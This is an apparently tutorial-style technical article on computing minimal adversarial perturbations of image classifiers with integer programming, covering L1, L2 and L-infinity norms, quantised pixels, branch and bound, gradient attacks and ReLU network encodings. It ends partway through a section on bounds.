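# Finding minimal adversarial perturbations with integer programming: L1, L2 and L-infinity limits and quantised inputs

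## The smallest change that fools a classifier, and what an integer program is

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and returns a label. Most classifiers compute a score f_c(x) for each class c and return the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input that gives another class the highest score, so the classifier returns a wrong label for an image that may look unchanged to a person.

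*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the problem in the form that later work adopted: given an image and a wrong label, find the closest valid image that receives that label. Finding that image exactly is hard in general, and the 2013 paper used an approximation. Integer programming is a family of optimisation methods for problems with whole-number decisions. If the classifier is small enough, these methods can find the closest image exactly and prove that no smaller change works. They also suit digital images, because pixels take only whole-number values.

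### Measuring a change

Which adversarial image is closest to the original depends on how one measures distance. In an image of three pixels, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, the perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0) raises the first pixel by 3 levels, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 7. Its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is √(9 + 16) = 5. Its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change, is 4. Papers usually rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255 and the three norms become about 0.027, 0.020 and 0.016.

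The perturbation δ = (5, 0, 0) measures 5 in all three norms. It is smaller than the previous perturbation in L1, larger in L-infinity, and the same size in L2. Which perturbation is smallest therefore depends on the norm. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, and they do not choose a best one.

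### Two forms of the problem

The minimum distortion of an input x with label c is the answer to this problem, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, state it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_t(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some class t ≠ c, with x + δ a valid image.

The other form of the problem is to decide whether any misclassified input lies within a fixed budget ε. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) formulates this as maximising f_t − f_c over all valid inputs within distance ε of x and all classes t other than c. A misclassified input exists exactly when the maximum is positive, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds an input with a positive value or proves that no value exceeds zero.

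The minimum distortion tells us whether an adversarial example exists within any given budget. Conversely, a binary search over budgets finds the minimum distortion. For 8-bit images under the L-infinity norm, this search takes eight yes-or-no answers, because the minimum, if it exists, must be a whole number of levels between 1 and 255.

Some work counts an image as valid if each pixel is any real value from 0 to 1, while other work allows only quantised inputs, where each pixel takes one of 256 levels in that range. Every quantised image is also a valid continuous image, so the quantised minimum distortion is never smaller than the continuous one. A proof that no continuous perturbation within the budget fools the classifier therefore also holds for real image files, but a continuous perturbation that does fool it may stop working when the pixels are rounded to save the image.

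Croce and Hein count a tie between two classes as a successful attack, while Kim and Luedtke require the wrong class to score strictly higher. With continuous pixels, the stricter rule would usually leave no smallest perturbation, since one could always move a little closer to the tie.

The problem described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. In the targeted problem, the wrong label is chosen in advance. The untargeted minimum distortion is the smallest of the targeted minimums, which can vary widely. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. With their most effective objective, the mean L2 distortion was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. With ten classes, finding the exact untargeted minimum can require solving nine targeted programs. Kim and Luedtke combine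 these into one program by adding a yes-or-no variable for each alternative class.

### Linear programs, whole numbers and branch and bound

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. These can represent pixel levels or, if restricted to 0 and 1, facts about the classifier, such as whether a unit in a neural network is on or off. L1 and L-infinity limits become linear constraints, and an L2 limit becomes a quadratic one. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi accept both kinds.

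The whole-number requirement makes these problems hard. Dropping it leaves an ordinary linear program, called the relaxation, which a solver can handle directly. The relaxation allows every solution of the original problem, and others too, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

Suppose two pixel values can rise by d1 and d2 levels, both whole numbers. The wrong class trails the right one by 12 points, and each level recovers 5 points on the first pixel and 3 on the second. To find the smallest total change, we minimise d1 + d2 subject to 5·d1 + 3·d2 ≥ 12. The relaxation, which allows fractional levels, gives d1 = 2.4 and d2 = 0. Rounding d1 down to 2 recovers only 10 points, which is too few.

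Branch and bound proceeds by splitting. Since d1 cannot be 2.4, it must be at most 2 or at least 3, and each case is a new program with its own relaxation. (Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* uses a variable at 5.7, which must be at most 5 or at least 6.) The whole search for the two pixels takes seven relaxations:

| Case | Relaxed solution (d1, d2) | Total | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
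| No extra limits | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | Split on d1 |
| d1 ≥ 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | Whole numbers: first solution found |
| d1 ≤ 2 | (2, 0.67) | 2.67 | Split on d2 |
| d1 ≤ 2, d2 = 0 | None | – | Impossible: discard |
| d1 ≤ 2, d2 ≥ 1 | (1.8, 1) | 2.8 | Split on d1 |
| d1 ≤ 1, d2 ≥ 1 | (1, 2.33) | 3.33 | Worse than 3: discard |
| d1 = 2, d2 ≥ 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | No better than 3: discard |

The incumbent is the best whole-number solution found so far, here with a total of 3. The bound is the lowest relaxed total among the cases still open, and it climbs from 2.4 through 2.67 and 2.8 to 3. The optimality gap is the difference between the incumbent's total and the bound. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that the incumbent is optimal.

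Solvers shorten the search with cutting planes, extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but keep every whole-number one. A single cut would have been enough in the example, because the total must be a whole number and the relaxation puts it at 2.4 or more, so it is at least 3. Realistic problems are rarely this easy, and each yes-or-no variable can double the number of cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the running time of one widely used exact checker for neural networks as exponential in the number of units that could be either on or off within the perturbation budget.

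### What a stopped run still proves

A solver often reaches its time limit before the gap closes, but the optimum still lies between the incumbent and the bound. If a minimum-distortion run stops with an incumbent of 0.30 and a bound of 0.22, a perturbation of norm 0.30 changes the label and no perturbation of norm below 0.22 does. The bound holds even if the solver has found no incumbent.

The incumbent is often better than the gap suggests. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* shows the log of one run on a standard test problem. The solver started with a solution of about 157,345 and a bound of 38,894. Before it branched, it had found a solution of 40,005, which turned out to be optimal. It then explored 313,128 cases, which raised the bound but did not improve the solution.

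A fixed-budget run returns only "unknown" if time runs out before the solver settles the sign of the maximum. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) allowed one hour for each such check on a single input. Two of their checks on an MNIST network with 200 hidden units stayed unknown under every encoding they tried.

### Gradient-based attacks

Exact methods do not scale to the large networks in common use, so most robustness figures come from gradient-based attacks. These attacks use a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss, and how fast the loss would rise under a small change.

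The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step. It moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x)).

For a classifier with a linear score w·x, this perturbation shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest shift possible under an L-infinity budget of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that separates threes and sevens, and with ε = 0.25 the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only near x, so one large step can miss the worst perturbation.

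Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient methods do not reach. An exact solver run to completion would find any such points.

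PGD needs a fresh run for every budget. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation directly. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where g is the amount by which the target class trails the highest other score, and zero once it leads. The constant c sets the exchange rate between a small change and a wrong label. If c is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the search heads straight for the target and ends up further away than necessary. When they compared loss functions, Carlini and Wagner therefore tried 20 values of c by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. Their finished attack also starts from several random points, since a single descent can get stuck.

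The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein replaces the classifier's scores with linear approximations near the current point, which makes the boundary between two classes a plane. It projects both the current point and the original image onto that plane, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. Whenever the new point has a wrong label, the attack records it, steps back a tenth of the way towards the original and continues. Finally, a short search along the line to the original image reduces the size of the best perturbation found.

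Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, because it finds a perturbation of that norm that works, but a failed attack gives no lower bound. It is difficult to tell from attacks alone how loose the upper bounds are. Croce and Hein found that existing attacks sometimes overestimate the minimum drastically. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Because the true minimum was unknown, it scored each implementation against the smallest perturbation that any of them had found, so an attack can get the top score and still be far from optimal.

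Relaxations give lower bounds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calls methods that use only relaxations incomplete, because they over-approximate what the network can output and so may fail to certify a true claim, though they never certify a false one. Complete methods, such as integer programming, continue until they prove the claim true or false. To combine approaches, Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, suggest giving the solver a perturbation found by gradient descent as its first incumbent.

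### From tree ensembles to neural networks

An early exact program dealt with tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, each checking whether one feature is below a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the sum gives the class. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gave each threshold test a yes-or-no variable and used linear constraints to tie those variables to the leaves.

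A feature's K thresholds divide its range into K + 1 intervals, and moving the feature within one interval does not change the output. The smallest change that reaches another interval stops at its nearest edge, so only K + 1 distances matter for each feature. Kantchelian and colleagues computed those distances in advance and used them as fixed weights. Even the L2 problem then has a linear objective, because the distances are squared before the solver starts.

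The tests used 100 MNIST images of twos and sixes. Tree ensembles had test errors of 0.25% or less, yet they were the easiest models to fool in every norm. The solver could not finish on a hardened ensemble, which was trained on millions of perturbed images with up to 28 altered pixels each. After a day on a six-core machine, the search was still growing. The hardened model's figures are therefore the best perturbations found within an hour, which are only upper bounds on the minimum. In L1, L2 and L-infinity, these bounds are below the original model's proved minima, which is good evidence that hardening made the model weaker in those norms. The hardened model also appears to force an attacker to change more pixels, but this is less certain because a longer search might have found perturbations that change fewer. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) later used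 the integer program as the strongest possible attack by someone with full access to the model.

Integer programs for neural networks followed in 2017. Cheng and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest L1 norm across all inputs that the network classifies with at least a chosen confidence, so their result describes the network rather than a single image. They required at least two other classes to match the original class's score, which is a stricter condition than a wrong label. Solving the program took at most 1.5 seconds for a network with 15 hidden units, but 2,247 seconds for one with 60 inputs and 70 hidden units, even with 360-fold parallel computation.

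Fischetti and Jo started from a fixed MNIST image and looked for the smallest L1 change that makes the network classify it as the digit five places on, so that a 0 becomes a 5. They required the target's score to exceed every other score by 20%, so their distances are at least as large as the minimum without that margin. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. Their networks used ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged, and one yes-or-no variable per unit records which.

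With a 300-second limit on a laptop, the solver proved optimality for every image on a network with 24 hidden units, taking one second on average. On a network with 70 hidden units, it proved optimality for only 7% of images and left an average gap of 71.8%. When Fischetti and Jo computed tighter bounds on each unit's values before running the solver, it proved optimality for 67% of images and the average gap fell to 11.4%.

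The targeted L1 problem has since become a standard test for people who work on solvers. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses language models to search for formulations that solve faster, includes it among its test problems.

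## A linear classifier on three pixels: the norm limits with continuous and whole-number inputs

A linear classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. It has no hidden units, so an integer program can describe it without extra variables. Any remaining difficulty comes from the norm and from restricting pixel values to whole numbers.

Take an image of three pixels, A = 100, B = 150 and C = 200, and a classifier with two classes. The wrong class trails the right one by 13 points. Raising A by one level recovers 5 of those points, raising B recovers 3 and raising C recovers 2. If a, b and c are the changes in levels, the label flips when

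5a + 3b + 2c ≥ 13.

A tie counts as a flip here, as it does for Croce and Hein. If a weight were negative, the attacker would lower that pixel instead of raising it, and the rest of the argument would be the same.

### The three norms as constraints

Write δᵢ for the change in pixel i. Each norm can enter a program as a budget ε or as the quantity to minimise:

| Norm | As a budget | As an objective |
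|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel | Minimise t, where t ≥ δᵢ and t ≥ −δᵢ for every pixel |
| L1 | Sum of uᵢ ≤ ε, where uᵢ ≥ δᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −δᵢ | Minimise the sum of uᵢ, with the same conditions on uᵢ |
| L2 | Sum of δᵢ² ≤ ε² | Minimise the sum of δᵢ² |

The L-infinity limit is the simplest because it only bounds the change to each pixel separately. The L1 limit needs an auxiliary variable uᵢ for each pixel, since an absolute value is not linear. The conditions uᵢ ≥ δᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −δᵢ force uᵢ to be at least |δᵢ|. Even if uᵢ is larger, keeping the sum of the uᵢ within the limit also keeps the sum of the absolute changes within it. A solver that minimises the sum of the uᵢ will set each uᵢ to |δᵢ|.

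The quadratic L2 limit keeps the relaxation manageable because it is convex: every point on the line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Minimising the squared norm gives the same perturbation as minimising the norm and avoids the square root. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the L1, L2 and L-infinity objectives and point out that none of them adds a whole-number variable. Their L2 formulation also needs no auxiliary variables, although Kim and Luedtke found in preliminary tests that a version with auxiliary variables ran faster.

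The pixel range adds two more bounds per pixel. Pixel A starts at 100, so its change a must lie between −100 and 155. Under an L-infinity budget, the range and the budget combine into a single interval for each pixel.

The last ingredient is the grid. Kim and Luedtke keep each pixel xᵢ on the scale from 0 to 1 and add a whole-number variable yᵢ = 255xᵢ, which runs from 0 to 255. In the example a, b and c already count levels, so it is enough to declare them whole. The full L1 program is then:

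- minimise u₁ + u₂ + u₃
- subject to 5a + 3b + 2c ≥ 13
- u₁ ≥ a and u₁ ≥ −a, u₂ ≥ b and u₂ ≥ −b, u₃ ≥ c and u₃ ≥ −c
- −100 ≤ a ≤ 155, −150 ≤ b ≤ 105, −200 ≤ c ≤ 55
- a, b and c whole numbers.

On the grid, an L-infinity budget between two levels allows the same images as the lower level. For example, a budget of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, so it allows the same quantised images as a budget of 25 levels.

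### Continuous pixels: a formula

If pixels can take any real value and the range does not get in the way, no solver is necessary. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the minimum distortion of a linear classifier as

(points to recover) ÷ (dual norm of the weights).

The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other and L2 is its own dual. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, by which a perturbation can change the classifier's score by at most its own norm times the dual norm of the weights. For each norm, some perturbation reaches this bound. With more than two classes, one computes the quotient for every wrong class and takes the smallest.

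For the weights (5, 3, 2) this gives:

- L1: 13/5 = 2.6, at (2.6, 0, 0). Every level costs the same, so the whole change goes to the pixel with the largest weight.
- L-infinity: 13/(5 + 3 + 2) = 1.3, at (1.3, 1.3, 1.3). Once one pixel has moved by 1.3, moving the others as far costs nothing.
- L2: 13/√38, or about 2.11, at roughly (1.71, 1.03, 0.68). Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight. The squared norm is 169/38, about 4.45.

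Hein and Andriushchenko describe the same pattern for classifiers in general, with sparse L1 perturbations that sometimes change a single feature and small L-infinity perturbations that change every feature.

The formula fails when its solution would push a pixel outside the allowed range. Suppose A starts at 254, so a can be at most 1. The L1 optimum then raises A by 1 and changes B by 8/3 to gain the remaining 8 points, for a total change of about 3.67. The L-infinity optimum rises from 1.3 to 1.6. Hein and Andriushchenko also solve this version, in time proportional to d log d for d pixels, which is about how long it takes to sort them.

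The FAB attack performs this same projection at every step, using a plane that approximates the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, that plane is the boundary itself, so one projection finds the exact minimum. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 1.3 levels also reaches the L-infinity optimum exactly. In this example, an exact solver therefore cannot improve on a gradient-based attack when the pixels are continuous.

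### Whole-number levels

Restricting the changes to whole levels gives different minimums. The table compares them with the result of rounding each continuous optimum to the nearest level.

| Norm | Continuous optimum | Rounded | Points recovered | Cost when rounded | Whole-number minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.6 | (3, 0, 0) | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| L-infinity | 1.3 | (1, 1, 1) | 10: fails | – | 2 |
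| L2, squared | 4.45 | (2, 1, 1) | 15 | 6 | 5 |

The perturbation (2, 1, 0) recovers exactly 13 points and attains the whole-number minimum in all three norms. No perturbation that is smaller in any of these norms recovers enough points. A total change of two levels recovers at most 10, as does moving every pixel by one level. With a squared L2 norm of 4 or less, the best choices are (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0), which also recover 10.

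The effect of rounding depends on the norm. Under L-infinity, the rounded image keeps its original label. Under L2, the rounded image fools the classifier, but its norm is √6 (about 2.45), while the true minimum is √5 (about 2.24). Under L1, rounding happens to work because 2.6 rounds up, whereas the 2.4 in the earlier two-pixel example rounded down and failed. Carlini and Wagner round their continuous solutions and, where necessary, repair them by changing one pixel value at a time.

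Always rounding away from zero is safer. For a linear classifier, it changes the score by at least as much as the continuous solution does, and it cannot leave the pixel range because the limits of the range are whole levels. For L1 and L-infinity it is also optimal. The L-infinity minimum must be a whole number of at least 1.3, and moving every pixel by 2 works. In L1, the continuous optimum moves each pixel to the limit of its range before changing the next, starting with the largest weight, so at most one pixel ends on a fraction, and rounding it up adds less than one level. In both norms, the whole-number minimum is therefore the continuous minimum rounded up. In L2, rounding away from zero gives (2, 2, 1), with a squared norm of 9.

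With many pixels, the grid can matter much more. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 pixels, each recovering 1 point per level, and the wrong class trails by 100 points. The continuous L2 optimum moves every pixel by 100/784, or about 0.13 of a level, so rounding to the nearest level removes the perturbation. On the grid, the L2 optimum moves 100 pixels by one level each. The L2 minimum rises from about 3.6 levels to 10, and the L-infinity minimum from about 0.13 to 1, while the L1 minimum stays at 100.

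The rule for ties also affects the result on a grid. Since (2, 1, 0) only ties, it would not count as adversarial under Kim and Luedtke's stricter rule, and the attacker would need 14 points. The L1 and L-infinity minimums would stay at 3 and 2, but the squared L2 minimum would rise from 5 to 6.

### Why L2 is harder on the grid

For L1, a greedy method finds the whole-number minimum. Changing any pixel by one level adds 1 to the L1 norm, so at each step the attacker changes the pixel with the largest weight among those that still have room within the pixel range. This is optimal because moving a level from a smaller weight to a larger one never reduces the change in the score.

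For L-infinity, one can try successive radii, each of which takes one pass over the pixels. At a radius of 1, the best perturbation moves every pixel by one level and recovers 10 points. At a radius of 2, it recovers 20, so the minimum radius is 2.

Under the squared L2 norm, levels have different prices. Moving a pixel by one level costs 1, by two levels 4 and by three levels 9, so its successive levels cost 1, 3, 5 and so on. Each level of the same pixel still recovers the same number of points. The attacker has to recover 13 points as cheaply as possible from this list:

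| Level | Points | Cost | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B, first | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C, first | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, second | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| A, third | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B, second | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C, second | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

This is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses among indivisible items that each have a value (here, points) and a size (here, the increase in the squared L2 norm). A natural greedy rule takes the items in order of points per unit of size. The first three items bring 10 points for a total size of 3. A's second level comes next and raises the totals to 15 points and a size of 6. The result is (2, 1, 1), the same answer that rounding gave. The rule adds C before A's second level, which then makes C unnecessary.

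Removing superfluous levels afterwards would fix this case, since dropping C leaves exactly 13 points with a squared L2 norm of 5, but it does not always help. If 11 points must be recovered, and one pixel recovers 10 points per level while another recovers 1, the greedy rule takes two levels of the stronger pixel, for a squared L2 norm of 4. Neither level can be dropped, but one level of each pixel would also recover 11 points, with a squared L2 norm of 2.

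Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, start from the continuous output of an attack and look for a whole-number image that still fools the classifier but is hard for a detector to notice. In one version, changing a pixel by ℓ levels adds a penalty of ℓ²/σ², where σ² is an estimate of the variance at that pixel, so changes are penalised less where the image is already noisy. They approximate the classifier as linear and minimise the total penalty minus λ times the points recovered, which gives one small problem per pixel. For a pixel that recovers g points per level, the best change is λgσ²/2, rounded to the nearest whole number and kept within a set range. They then use a binary search to look for the smallest λ for which the image fools the real classifier.

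If σ² is 1 everywhere, the squared L2 norm measures the perturbation, and raising λ adds levels in the greedy order. In the three-pixel example, values of λ between 0.5 and 0.6 give (1, 1, 1), and 0.6 gives (2, 1, 1). No value gives (2, 1, 0), because raising λ always adds C's first level before A's second.

The loss from the greedy rule is limited, however. Suppose the attacker could use a fraction of the last level. After the first three items, the attacker still needs 3 points, and A's second level gives 5 points and adds 3 to the total. Three-fifths of that level would therefore be enough, adding 1.8 and bringing the total to 4.8. No whole-number solution can have a total below this bound. The greedy total exceeds it by less than the last level adds. That amount is a large share of the total on three pixels, but it should be a small share on the images that Bonnet and colleagues used,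 which have 150,528 pixel values each.

Dynamic programming can find the exact minimum without branch and bound by building a table of the best result for every budget. The table below adds one pixel at a time and records the most points available for each squared L2 budget.

| Pixels in use | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
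| A, B and C | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

Each entry comes from comparing the possible changes to the new pixel. For example, with A and B and a budget of 5, moving B by one level uses 1 of the budget and recovers 3 points, and using the remaining 4 on A recovers another 10. The bottom row first reaches 13 at a budget of 5, which proves that 5 is the minimum.

*The nonlinear knapsack problem* (Hochbaum, 1995) gives an exact algorithm for a more general version, with a running time that grows with nB² for n variables and a budget of B. Such algorithms are called pseudo-polynomial because their running time depends on the size of the budget, not just on the number of digits needed to write it down. This makes the algorithm slow for images, where an L2 budget of 2 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 510 levels, so B = 510² = 260,100.

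The difficulty disappears if all non-zero weights have the same size. Every level then recovers the same number of points, so choosing the levels that use the least budget first is exact. Kim and Luedtke use this method in the first layer of binarised networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. For an L2 budget, they move every pixel with a non-zero weight by the same number of levels, as far as the budget and the pixel range allow, and then add single levels until no more fit.

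### What the grid gives the solver

The L1 norm, the L-infinity norm and the squared L2 norm of a quantised perturbation are all whole numbers when measured in levels, so a solver can round up any lower bound on them. In the L2 example, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 4.45 on the squared norm, so the true minimum is at least 5. If the solver's incumbent is already (2, 1, 0), which has a squared norm of 5, the solver can stop without branching. The L1 bound of 2.6 rounds up to 3 and the L-infinity bound of 1.3 rounds up to 2, which are also the true minimums.

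For L2, this shortcut does not always give the true minimum. If the wrong class trailed by 16 points, the relaxation would give 256/38, or about 6.7, which rounds up to 7. The true minimum is 8, at (2, 2, 0). No three whole numbers have squares that add up to 7, and a squared norm of 6 recovers at most 15 points. In the example with 784 equal weights, the bound rounds up from 12.8 to 13, far below the true minimum of 100.

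A tighter relaxation uses the fact that, for whole numbers, δ² is the sum of the first |δ| odd numbers. If u is the absolute change in a pixel and z stands for its square, the linear constraints are z ≥ u, z ≥ 3u − 2, z ≥ 5u − 6 and so on, one for each level. Between whole numbers, the smallest z they allow is larger than u², which makes the relaxation tighter. This raises the bound from 4.45 to 4.8 in the three-pixel example and from 12.8 to 100 in the example with 784 pixels, but it requires more constraints, up to 255 for each pixel.

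Solvers do not always detect that an objective can take only whole-number values. The open-source solver SCIP tries to, according to SCIP's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, and if it succeeds, it stops as soon as the gap is below 1. It also checks whether rescaling would give the objective whole-number values. This matters for pixels stored on the scale from 0 to 1, where the L1 norm moves in steps of 1/255 and the squared L2 norm in steps of 1/65,025. SCIP does not accept a quadratic objective directly, so the user has to minimise a new variable constrained to be at least the squared norm, and can declare that variable an integer.

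In the Gurobi support forum thread *Updating of Best Bound based on integrality of objective function value*, Hendrik described a run with an incumbent of 23 and a bound of 22.34. Every possible objective value was whole, so 23 was already optimal, but the solver kept working to close the gap. Someone suggested in a reply setting the solver to stop once the gap fell just below 1. Declaring the variables in the objective as whole numbers also solved the problem.

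The auxiliary variables uᵢ in the L1 program can also be either declared whole or left continuous. They take whole values at the optimum even if they are left continuous, because each one equals |δᵢ| there. According to the forum reply, leaving such a variable continuous gives the solver one less requirement to meet, but declaring it whole may help the solver simplify the program and detect that the objective is a whole number.

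Only the minimum-distortion form of the problem has this advantage. In the fixed-budget form, the objective is the difference between two class scores, which is a whole number only if the weights are. The grid still helps there by limiting the number of budgets worth testing.

### Bisection on the budget

Bisection, the binary search over budgets that Tjeng and colleagues also mention, works for all three norms. In the three-pixel example, the wrong class is still 3 points behind at a squared L2 budget of 4 and ties at a budget of 5, so the minimum is 5.

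With continuous pixels, bisection only narrows the minimum down to an interval. On the grid it ends with the exact value, after a number of steps that depends on how many values the norm can take. For an image of 784 pixels:

| Norm, in levels | Largest possible value | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 255 | 8 |
| L1 | 784 × 255 = 199,920 | 18 |
| L2, squared | 784 × 255² = 50,979,600 | 26 |

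Even 26 steps are few, so the total time depends mostly on how long each one takes. Budgets close to the minimum are usually the hardest. It tends to be easy to prove that no perturbation succeeds when the budget is far below the minimum, and it is easy to find a successful one when the budget is far above it.

Kim and Luedtke use a variant that starts from a small budget, doubles it until the solver fails to prove the image safe, and then bisects. They stop after six runs of up to an hour each, so they usually end with a range of budgets. The lower end of the range is proved, but the upper end is less certain because their procedure treats a run that times out the same as one that finds a misclassified image.

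### How many images a budget contains

A grid makes the set of allowed images finite, but under L-infinity there are too many to check one by one, even when ε is one level. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the search space as every combination of whole-number changes from −ε to ε. With ε equal to one level, each pixel can go down, stay or go up, so 784 pixels give 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Pixels at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, but even if every pixel were at one end of the range, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

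An L1 budget of one level allows at most 1,568 changed images, because only one pixel can change, by one level up or down. A squared L2 budget of 1 allows the same images. Checking them all takes a fraction of a second on a small classifier. But the number grows to about 1.2 million for an L1 budget of two levels and 644 million for three. In their main tests, Kim and Luedtke start the search at an L1 budget of 1 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 255 levels, and lower it if the solver cannot prove the image safe.

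The number of images within the budget is a poor measure of how hard the problem is for methods better than enumeration. For the linear classifier, a single pass over the pixels solves the problem for an L-infinity budget of one level, despite the 3⁷⁸⁴ images, because each pixel contributes its points independently. L2 is harder on the grid, even though a squared budget of 1 allows far fewer images. Hidden units remove this independence, because the effect of changing one pixel then depends on the values of the other pixels.

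## ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10: exact search with continuous pixels

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs y = max(z, 0). The unit is on when z is positive, so y = z, and off when z is negative, so y = 0. The last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums, without taking the maximum.

If we knew which hidden units were on, every score would be a linear function of the pixels, as in the three-pixel classifier. Finding the smallest perturbation would take one linear program, or one convex quadratic program for L2, with constraints to keep each unit in its state. But the states depend on the perturbed image, and 100 hidden units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. An integer programming solver searches these combinations by branch and bound.

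Tjeng and colleagues showed in a 2017 paper, revised in 2019, that a solver can often rule out most of the combinations before the search starts. They let each pixel take any real value from 0 to 1.

### Encoding one unit

Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and the program can simply state y = z. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. Only a unit that could be either on or off needs a binary variable s, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Four inequalities connect s to y and z:

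- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

When s = 0, the conditions y ≤ u·s and y ≥ 0 give y = 0. Then y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0, as it should for a unit that is off. The remaining condition becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds.

When s = 1, the condition y ≤ z − l·(1 − s) becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. The condition y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, and y ≤ u always holds. The two inequalities that contain s are big-M constraints, which are linear constraints that a binary variable switches on or off using a constant.

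As an example, take a unit with z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and an image in which both pixels are 0.5, so z = 0.5. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, z can move by up to 5ε in either direction. A budget of 0.2 therefore gives l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, and the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 1.5s and y ≤ z + 0.5(1 − s).

For the original image, s = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.5, which is impossible, so s must be 1 and y = 0.5. If a perturbation lowers z to −0.3, s = 1 would require both y ≤ −0.3 and y ≥ 0, so s must be 0 and y = 0.

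In the relaxation, s can take any value from 0 to 1. At z = 0 the correct output is 0, but s = 0.25 also allows y = 0.375. Plotted with z across and y upwards, the points that the relaxation allows form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No convex relaxation can be tighter if the bounds on z are the only information available. Looser bounds give a larger triangle, as the same unit shows:

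| Bounds on z | Where they come from | Largest y at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Budget of 0.05 | Always on, no binary variable |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | Budget of 0.2 | 0.375 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | Budget of 0.2, same constant on both sides | 0.75 |
| −2 to 3 | Whole pixel range | 1.2 |
| −3 to 3 | Whole pixel range, same constant on both sides | 1.5 |

The rows with the same constant on both sides correspond to programs that replace l with −M and u with M, where M is a single large number. Cheng and colleagues wrote their constraints this way, while Fischetti and Jo kept separate bounds.

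### From the budget to the bounds

A small budget keeps the pixels close to their original values, which narrows the range of z in every layer. More units are then always on or always off, and the others get smaller triangles. The tightness of the bounds also depends on the method used to compute them.

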